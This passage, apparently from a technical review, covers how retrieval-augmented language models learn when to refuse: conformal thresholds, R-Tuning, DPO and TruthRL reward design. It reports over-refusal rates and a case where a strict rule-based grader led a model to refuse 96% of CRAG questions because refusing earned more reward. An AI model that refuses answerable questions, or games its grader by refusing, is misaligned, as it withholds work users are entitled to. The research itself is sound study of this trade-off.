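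Setting a minimum share of answerable questions that a system must attempt also makes it possible to compare whole systems fairly. Thakur and colleagues did this for 40 configurations of recent models. Among those that attempted at least 95% of the answerable questions, the best without retrieval correctly refused 21.0% of the unanswerable ones. The best with a single search, Gemma 4 31B, correctly refused 83.3%. Because these are the best of 40 results, picked afterwards, a new test might show a smaller gap. But average correct refusals also rose with a single search, from 17.1% to 56.4%, and average attempts rose from 90.6% to 97.3%. When the models could search repeatedly, average correct refusals fell to 46.4%. These rates don't measure how many of the attempted answers were wrong.

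### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A cutoff that had a 10% error rate on the tuning questions may have a higher one on new questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its cutoffs on held-out questions and claims no formal guarantee. Other methods from 2026 do offer a guarantee, typically that the error rate among the questions the model answers will stay below a chosen limit, with a confidence of, for example, 95%.

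*I-CALM* (2026) describes a procedure that is simple enough to follow on the invented table. Suppose the limit is 10%. Start with the strictest cutoff, 0.9, which gave 8 errors in 150 answers. If the true error rate were 10%, there would be only a 3% chance of seeing so few errors, so the cutoff passes. The next cutoff, 0.8, gave 25 errors in 250. That would happen more than half the time at a true rate of 10%, so it fails and the procedure stops. The guarantee lowers coverage from 50% to 30%. (*I-CALM* extends this to several starting points, with a stricter test for each.)

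*BalanceRAG* (2026) does something similar for a system that first tries to answer without passages and retrieves them only if it isn't confident enough. Each stage has its own cutoff, and the method certifies the two cutoffs together, which loses less coverage than certifying each separately. Of the methods with a guarantee, it is the closest to the two-stage rule.

The guarantees seem to hold when their assumptions do. Conformal methods use labelled examples to set limits without assuming that the model's scores are accurate. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), at most one certified setting in 261 exceeded its limit on test questions. But on a version of Natural Questions where 80% of the outputs were wrong, the method could certify nothing, even with a limit of 20%.

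A high error rate restricts any such method. If a share $\mu$ of the answers would be wrong and the limit is $\alpha$, even a score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one could allow coverage of at most

$$\frac{1-\mu}{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\mu=0.8$ and $\alpha=0.2$ that is 25%, and real scores are much less accurate. Better retrieval may therefore increase coverage more than a better method for setting the cutoff.

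*CARE* (2026) tested a rule that withholds a whole medical summary if its least well-supported sentence scores too low. To guarantee that the share of summaries released with an unsupported sentence stayed below 15%, the rule rejected between 28% and 84% of all summaries, depending on the test. It also rejected between 6% and 73% of the summaries that had no unsupported sentence.

A system can remove doubtful claims instead of refusing to answer. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tried this on search agents built with GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B. With stricter limits, the answers had better support but fewer claims, and sometimes nothing was left. When a question asks for one fact, such as the library's opening date, removing the only claim amounts to a refusal.

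A guarantee may also offer less than users expect. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that conformal limits hold on average over many inputs. A system could meet a 10% limit overall and still be wrong on half its answers about small-town libraries. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that the cutoff needs recalibrating when the questions or documents change, and that a stricter cutoff can't make up for an unreliable score.

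The guarantee also depends on how errors are defined in the labelled examples. *Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores an answer by how much the passages raise its probability. It can certify that answers are faithful to the passages, and it refuses everything if no cutoff passes. If the passage gives 1921 as the answer to the question about the Ostrey library, that answer is faithful, so it would not count as an error.

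## Training a model to refuse correctly when it is given passages

People who control a model's weights can train it to refuse, so the system doesn't have to filter its answers afterwards. Every training method needs a rule for which responses to encourage, and much of the difference between methods comes from that rule. It can depend on whether the model knows the answer, whether the passages contain it, or whether the response was right.

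### Fine-tuning on chosen responses

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model many questions, each with a target response, and adjusts the weights to make those responses more likely. If every target is the reference answer, the model learns to answer everything. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on CRAG, and it stopped refusing. Without passages, its accuracy fell from 40.1% to 28.9% and its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 71.1%. They suggest that training a model to state facts it hasn't already learned teaches it to make things up. With passages, the damage was much smaller, probably because the passages often contained the target answer and the model could learn to find it there.

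R-Tuning uses repeated sampling to find the training questions that the model can't answer, and changes their target answers to "I don't know". The other questions keep their reference answers. Without passages, R-Tuning raised Llama's refusals on CRAG by 19.3 percentage points compared with prompting alone, but accuracy fell by 14.3 points, so most of the new refusals replaced right answers. With passages, refusals rose by 10.8 points and accuracy fell by only 0.4.

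A model trained to refuse can also refuse questions unlike those in its training data. After R-Tuning on CRAG, the model refused 91.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 83.0% to 2.4%.

A third method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, trains a model on its own responses. The model writes 64 responses to each question, including its reasoning. If it can answer the question, the experimenter keeps a response that reaches the right answer, and otherwise one that ends in "I don't know". With passages, this method gave Qwen2.5-7B an average truthfulness score of 11.0 over four datasets, compared with 2.1 for R-Tuning. For Llama, R-Tuning scored higher, at −8.7 compared with −15.8, so neither method is reliably better.

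### Problems with the training labels

Joren and colleagues had less success with "I don't know" targets. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved passages, separately for MuSiQue and HotpotQA. They trained one version only on reference answers. For the second, they changed the target to "I don't know" for a random fifth of the questions, and for the third, they chose that fifth only from questions with insufficient context. The table gives percentages.

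| Training | MuSiQue: right / wrong / refused | HotpotQA: right / wrong / refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 / 59.4 / 11.8 | 46.6 / 44.2 / 9.2 |
| Reference answers only | 31.4 / 68.6 / 0 | 43.4 / 56.6 / 0 |
| "I don't know" for a random fifth | 23.0 / 75.8 / 1.2 | 41.6 / 57.6 / 0.8 |
| "I don't know" for a fifth, all insufficient | 23.0 / 74.8 / 2.2 | 41.2 / 56.8 / 2.0 |

Training with "I don't know" examples made the model refuse slightly more often than training on answers alone, but all three trained versions refused less often and gave more wrong answers than the untrained model.

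Two choices probably contributed. The 2,000 HotpotQA training questions came from a set in which 56% had insufficient context, so about 1,120 of them likely did too. Only 400 of those had "I don't know" as the target, so the other 720 or so still taught the model to answer without enough evidence. Joren and colleagues also report that the training was unstable and that results varied widely between saved versions. They kept the version with the most right answers, which favours guessing for the same reason that accuracy does.

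Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Honest AI*, instead chose which questions the model should refuse without checking what it knew. They entered a competition based on CRAG, in which a wrong answer lost a point and a refusal scored zero. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the competition's questions, keeping the original answer only if the question compared things or had a false premise, or if the answer was yes, no, true or false. They replaced every other answer with "I don't know", so the model learned which types of question to refuse but nothing about its own knowledge.

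This won first place on false-premise questions in one of the competition's tasks. The overall score was 0.096 on 323 questions, where refusing every question scores zero. Chen and colleagues then added a second model that answered questions about films from retrieved pages. On 300 questions, accuracy rose by 2.6 points and the share of wrong answers by 1.3 points, which raised the score from 0.073 to 0.086. The increase in score is equivalent to about four extra right answers, so it could easily be chance.

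### Putting passages in the training examples

The R-Tuning used by Zhou and colleagues had no passages in its examples, and they compared it with training that did. They took the same questions and made four versions of the training set, differing in the passages and the targets:

- **Irrelevant:** only irrelevant passages, with the right answer as the target if the model knows it and "I don't know" if not.
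- **Helpful:** only helpful passages, with the right answer as the target every time.
- **Mixed:** helpful and irrelevant passages together, again always with the right answer.
- **Combined:** all the examples from the irrelevant and mixed versions.

The table shows how each version of Qwen-2.5-7B handled the two main test conditions. The shares of right and wrong answers were calculated from the published rates, assuming the test used the 300 questions described earlier. Over-refusal is the share of known questions that the model refused to answer.

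| Training | Ten irrelevant: right / wrong / refused | Over-refusal | One helpful, nine irrelevant: right / wrong / refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 / 53.0 / 36.3 | 35.5% | 86.3 / 13.7 / 0 |
| R-Tuning | 8.3 / 20.0 / 71.7 | 67.8% | 79.3 / 13.7 / 7.0 |
| Irrelevant | 33.3 / 24.3 / 42.3 | 27.0% | 64.3 / 12.7 / 23.0 |
| Helpful | 40.0 / 60.0 / 0 | 0% | 82.7 / 17.3 / 0 |
| Mixed | 43.0 / 57.0 / 0 | 0% | 82.0 / 18.0 / 0 |
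| Combined | 41.0 / 53.0 / 6.0 | 2.0% | 82.7 / 17.3 / 0 |

With irrelevant passages, R-Tuning nearly doubled over-refusal. It still improved the truthfulness score, from about −42 to −12, because its refusals replaced many more wrong answers than right ones. Training on irrelevant passages worked better. The model refused fewer of the questions it could answer, gave three times as many right answers, and reached a truthfulness score of 9. It had apparently learned to ignore useless text and answer from memory.

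The helpful and mixed versions got 40–43% of the questions right with irrelevant passages, close to their closed-book score of 44%. Training therefore seems able to undo most of the harm that irrelevant text does to recall. But these models never refused, so they answered the rest wrongly.

Adding a helpful passage reverses the ranking, and the untrained model does best. The R-Tuned model refused 21 of the 300 questions but gave as many wrong answers as the untrained one, 41, so on balance its refusals only reduced the number of right answers. The model trained on irrelevant passages refused 69 questions, and gave 66 fewer right answers and only three fewer wrong ones than the untrained model. One would expect this, since its training included no useful passages and so taught it that text in the prompt doesn't help with a question it can't answer from memory.

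Training on the combined set did not fully correct this, even though the set pairs an unknown question with "I don't know" when all the passages are irrelevant and with the answer when one of them is helpful. The model learned to use helpful passages, but it refused only 6% of questions when all the passages were irrelevant, so correct targets were evidently not enough to teach this small model when to refuse.

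Zhou and colleagues also applied the two-stage rule at answer time to the model trained on irrelevant passages. With ten irrelevant passages, this combination gave a right answer or a correct refusal on 72.9% of questions, compared with 62.0% for training alone and 52.3% for the rule alone. As noted earlier, the figures for the rule don't fully add up.

### Preference training by what each source contains

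The experiments with R-Tuning suggest that training labels shouldn't be based on the model's memory alone when the model is also given passages. Sun and colleagues instead divide the training questions into the four groups described earlier, according to whether only the model's memory, only the passages, both or neither can supply the answer. The preferred response is "I don't know" when neither can supply the answer, and the right answer in the other three groups.

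They train on these preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. For any response $y$ to a prompt $x$, let

$$g(y) = \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the model gave the response before this training and $p_{\text{new}}$ the probability it gives now. If $a$ is the preferred response and $b$ the rejected one, training minimises

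$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(a) - g(b)]\big).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preferences count. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Either "1908" or "I don't know" can be the preferred response, depending on what the model knows and what the passages contain.

Sun and colleagues removed or changed each part of the method to test what it contributes. The first column of figures in the table shows the share of all questions that ended in a right answer or a correct refusal.

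| Version | Right answer or correct refusal | Right, of those it should answer | Refused, of those it should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.1% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Labels from passages alone | 58.9% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Labels from memory alone | 45.8% | 32.6% | 71.1% |
| No examples from the "neither" group | 48.2% | 73.3% | 0% |
| No preference training | 52.4% | 38.8% | 78.6% |
| No supervised fine-tuning | 37.1% | 54.6% | 3.5% |

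Labels from memory alone did much more harm than labels from passages alone. A model trained on memory-only labels refuses many questions that the passages answer. The error is the same as keeping closed-book labels after adding a helpful passage, but here it affects the model itself and not only the test. The comparison favors the full method, because the test applies the combined standard that the method was designed to meet.

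Without the "neither" group, the model never refused, so seeing examples of when to answer isn't enough to teach it to refuse. Leaving out the group in which memory has the answer but the passages don't lowered a measure of how well the model resists irrelevant passages from 68.9% to 47.9%. Supervised fine-tuning alone made the model refuse too readily, and the preference step alone hardly taught it to refuse.

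Wei and colleagues also tried DPO, on Llama-3.1-8B with CRAG's passages, but with simpler pairs. For questions the model never got right in sampling, they marked "I don't know" as better than a wrong answer. For the rest, they marked a right answer as better than a wrong one. The trained model's truthfulness score was 6.8, barely above the prompted model's 5.3. When they repeated the process with new pairs made by the trained model, the score rose to 28.0 by the third round but fell to 19.0 in the fourth. None of their pairs taught the model to prefer a right answer to a refusal, which may partly explain why their results differ from Sun and colleagues', although the models and tests also differ.

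### Why a two-way reward can't separate refusals from wrong answers

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts, so it doesn't need a target response for each question. Wei and colleagues compare two rewards for their method, TruthRL. The two-way reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including a refusal. The three-way reward differs only in giving 0 for a refusal.

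Two attempts at one question show the difference. Suppose the model doesn't know when the Ostrey library opened and has only the passage about the architect. It replies "I don't know" once and "1921" once. As with search agents, training depends on each attempt's advantage, meaning how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average.

Under the two-way reward, the refusal and the wrong answer both earn −1. Each reward equals the average, so neither attempt has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the question. Under the three-way reward, the refusal earns 0 and the wrong answer earns −1. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the refusal has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1, which makes the model more likely to refuse.

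Adding other attempts to the group gives these advantages.

| Attempts | Two-way: refusal / wrong / right | Three-way: refusal / wrong / right |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal, one wrong | 0 / 0 / – | +1 / −1 / – |
| One refusal, one right | −1 / – / +1 | −1 / – / +1 |
| One refusal, one wrong, one right | −0.71 / −0.71 / +1.41 | 0 / −1.22 / +1.22 |
| One refusal, two wrong, one right | −0.58 / −0.58 / +1.73 | +0.30 / −0.90 / +1.51 |

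A refusal and a wrong answer always have the same advantage under the two-way reward. Whenever one attempt is right, training discourages both. A refusal never counts as right, so the model refuses less and less. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, refusals quickly fell to almost nothing.

Under the three-way reward, a refusal scores above the group's average exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. This is the 50% break-even rule from the usual truthfulness score, applied to the model's own attempts. Without any labels for what the model knows, training discourages refusing a question when the passage makes most attempts right and encourages it when the passage leads most attempts to a wrong answer.

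Wei and colleagues tested whether such labels would help anyway, by giving a refusal +1 whenever sampling had shown that the model couldn't answer. With passages, this raised the two-way version's average truthfulness score from 4.5 to 11.7 but lowered the three-way version's from 25.6 to 23.2. They explain that the labels go out of date as the model learns.

However, models trained with a binary reward can still refuse. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trains Qwen3 reasoning models with a binary reward based on retrieved text, and the models learn to reply "I don't know" when their own knowledge runs out. They give 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA, a set of questions about entities, and 21.7% fewer on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Presumably a refusal can earn this reward because it contains no false claim, so the effect of a binary reward on refusals depends on whether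 it counts them as failures.

### TruthRL with and without passages

Wei and colleagues trained all their models on CRAG and tested them on four datasets. Their prompts allowed the model to answer from the references or its own knowledge, and to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG and on MuSiQue, a harder dataset that was not used in training. Each cell shows the closed-book result followed by the result with passages.

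| Method | CRAG: refused | CRAG: truthfulness | MuSiQue: refused | MuSiQue: truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 15.4% → 7.7% | −4.4 → 5.3 | 24.8% → 14.5% | −54.2 → −60.5 |
| Reference answers only | 0% → 0% | −42.1 → 1.4 | 0% → 0% | −81.9 → −69.8 |
| R-Tuning | 34.7% → 18.5% | −13.7 → 15.2 | 70.3% → 17.3% | −20.7 → −53.9 |
| Own selected responses | 11.5% → 6.1% | −7.6 → −3.7 | 19.6% → 18.1% | −58.0 → −55.7 |
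| Two-way reward | 0% → 0.2% | −14.5 → 20.8 | 0% → 0.2% | −67.2 → −47.6 |
| Three-way reward | 45.0% → 24.0% | 22.4 → 37.2 | 75.8% → 69.1% | −7.7 → −0.9 |

The three-way reward gave the highest truthfulness score in every column. On CRAG with passages, it also raised accuracy from the prompted model's 48.8% to 56.6%, so the improvement came from right answers as well as refusals. The two-way reward produced slightly higher accuracy, at 60.3%, but twice as many wrong answers. Switching from the two-way to the three-way reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and raised refusals by 23.8 points, so only about one in six of the extra refusals replaced a right answer. That makes the three-way reward the better choice unless wrong answers do very little harm.

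On CRAG, the three-way model's refusal rate still fell by 21 points when it had passages, but this time the change was an improvement because accuracy rose by 17.9 points and wrong answers by only 3.1. Right answers therefore replaced 85% of the lost refusals, compared with 14% for GPT-4 Turbo in the 2024 tests.

The contrast with R-Tuning is most striking on MuSiQue. The R-Tuned model refused 70.3% of the questions closed-book but only 17.3% with passages. Its wrong answers rose by 43 percentage points and its right answers by 10. The three-way version refused almost as often with passages as without them, and right answers accounted for nearly all of the small change. Its score of −0.9 is still slightly worse than it would get by refusing every question, because only about half of its answers are right.

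Access to external information raised every method's average truthfulness over the four datasets, and Wei and colleagues describe the benefit as consistent. In their full results, however, truthfulness fell in five of the 64 comparisons across two models, eight methods and four datasets. Two of the five involve the prompted Llama model, two involve R-Tuning, and one involves an older reinforcement-learning method that rewards the model for refusing questions outside its knowledge. Four of the five are on MuSiQue.

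It is also unclear how much of the change between the two settings comes from the passages. Wei and colleagues don't state whether they trained one model per method and tested it both ways, or trained separate models with and without passages. If they used the same model, its refusals on MuSiQue fell sharply because the prompt contained passages. If they trained separate models, the one with passages probably had fewer "I don't know" targets, since CRAG's passages would have let it answer more of the training questions. It may therefore have learned to refuse less.

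The paper says that fine-tuning on answers does more damage "in the no-retrieval setting", which suggests that separate models were trained with and without passages, but doesn't settle it. Either way, the results show how each complete system performs. The differences measure what passages do to a fixed model only if the same model was tested with and without them.

The comparison with Zhou and colleagues is uncertain for the same reason. Their R-Tuned model refused much more with irrelevant passages than with no passages, while Wei and colleagues' R-Tuned version of Llama refused less with passages on every dataset. The kind of passage may explain part of this difference, since MuSiQue's retrieved passages often contain some of the needed facts and Zhou and colleagues' passages contain none. Different training examples could also explain it.

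### How much a refusal should earn

Wei and colleagues also trained versions in which a refusal earned −0.5 or 0.5 instead of 0. These are the results on CRAG with passages. The last two columns subtract 1 and 3 points, respectively, for a wrong answer and give 0 for a refusal.

| Reward for refusing | Right | Wrong | Refused | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
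| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a reward of zero gives the best balance. It does when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, which is the scoring that a zero reward trains for. A reward of 0.5 raises the break-even chance from 50% to 75%, the same as a penalty of 3, and the model trained with that reward does best at that penalty. Someone deploying a system where errors do serious harm should therefore choose a reward to match. The negative reward, −0.5, seems a poor choice in any case. Compared with zero, it raised accuracy by 1.1 points but wrong answers by 7.5 points, and the zero-reward model scores higher even at the 25% break-even chance that a reward of −0.5 implies.

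These rewards are the same for every question, whereas Zhang and colleagues' reward for search agents varies with each question's estimated difficulty. *TIAR* (2026) changes the reward according to the mix of attempts during training, and includes TruthRL's three-way reward as a special case. It leaves retrieval to future work.

The grader matters as much as the reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with fixed rules, the model refused 96% of CRAG questions and answered none correctly. The rules probably marked many correct answers as wrong because of their wording, so refusing earned more reward than answering. This is the labelling problem described earlier, but it does more harm in training, because a strict grader teaches the model to stop answering as well as giving it a low score.

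TruthRL's most favourable result comes from a subset of difficult CRAG questions that almost none of the methods could answer. With passages, the three-way version refused 84.5% of them and answered the other 15.5% wrongly, while some of the other methods answered nearly all of them wrongly. The three-way version refused only 24.0% of the full set, so its refusals are clearly concentrated on questions it should refuse. But because refusing is nearly always correct on this subset, the result can't show whether the model also refuses questions it could answer. A matching subset of questions that the untrained model reliably answers would show that.

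On CRAG's comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger, the trained model improved mostly by choosing the right candidate more often. Accuracy rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, while refusals rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. Wei and colleagues say these questions tend to draw wrong answers because the candidates appear in the question.

### Larger models and tests by other researchers

TruthRL's gains shrink as the starting model gets better. On CRAG, training raised the truthfulness score by 31.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B, by 10.9 for Qwen2.5-32B and by 8.5 for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.3-70B can be compared with GPT-5, which Wei and colleagues tested without training it.

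| Model on CRAG | Right | Wrong | Refused | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 58.5% | 26.4% | 15.1% | 32.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, three-way reward | 57.9% | 17.3% | 24.8% | 40.6 |
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 42.3 |

GPT-5 answers more questions correctly than the trained Llama model but refuses far less often. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scores slightly higher, but at a penalty of 3, the trained Llama model leads by about 13 points. For the larger model, training no longer raised accuracy and mainly turned wrong answers into refusals. Nobody outside the companies that build models like GPT-5 can train them this way, so it is unknown whether a frontier model would benefit in the same way.

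A model trained to refuse in one setting may not refuse well in another. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, train a model of 3 billion parameters on questions labelled in advance as answerable or unanswerable, without retrieved passages. On an answerable question, the model earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for refusing. On an unanswerable one, it earns 0.3 for refusing, 1 for refusing and correctly explaining what is missing, and 0 otherwise. (Using the required format earns a separate point.)

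This reward discourages refusing unless the question is probably unanswerable. Suppose a question is answerable with probability $q$, the model would answer it correctly half the time if it is answerable, and the model can't explain what is missing if it isn't. Refusing earns $0.3(1-q) - q$ on average and answering earns $0.5q$, so refusing earns more only if $q$ is below 17%. If the model can always explain what is missing, the limit rises to 40%. The model is also penalized for refusing an answerable question when it doesn't know the answer, but it isn't penalized for guessing wrong. That makes sense for mathematics problems with a missing condition, which Liang and colleagues mainly train on, but it encourages guessing on a question about an obscure library.

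Thakur and colleagues tested this model with retrieved passages, along with two Trust-Align models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Preference training had taught the Trust-Align models to answer only from the retrieved documents and otherwise refuse. Compared with the models they started from, all three refused more of the unanswerable questions but attempted fewer of the answerable ones.

Trust-Align offered no better trade-off between refusing correctly and attempting answerable questions than choosing among untrained models and retrieval settings did. The highest rate of correct refusals among the untrained models was 87.7%. Trust-Align exceeded this only by attempting fewer answerable questions than any other configuration, and the difference was within the margin of error (the 95% interval for the smaller Trust-Align model was 85.3% to 92.3%).

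Part of this result comes from how the benchmark scores answers. It accepts right answers from memory, but Trust-Align was trained to refuse whenever the documents don't state the answer, so it loses credit for those refusals. Thakur and colleagues' measures also count attempts rather than right answers, so they could miss an improvement like TruthRL's, where accuracy and refusals rose together. They didn't test TruthRL, and its lead rests on its developers' own tests until someone else runs it on a benchmark that separates over-refusals from correct refusals. In the meantime, anyone considering a model trained to refuse should compare it with the version without that training, using a simple confidence threshold to make both refuse equally often.
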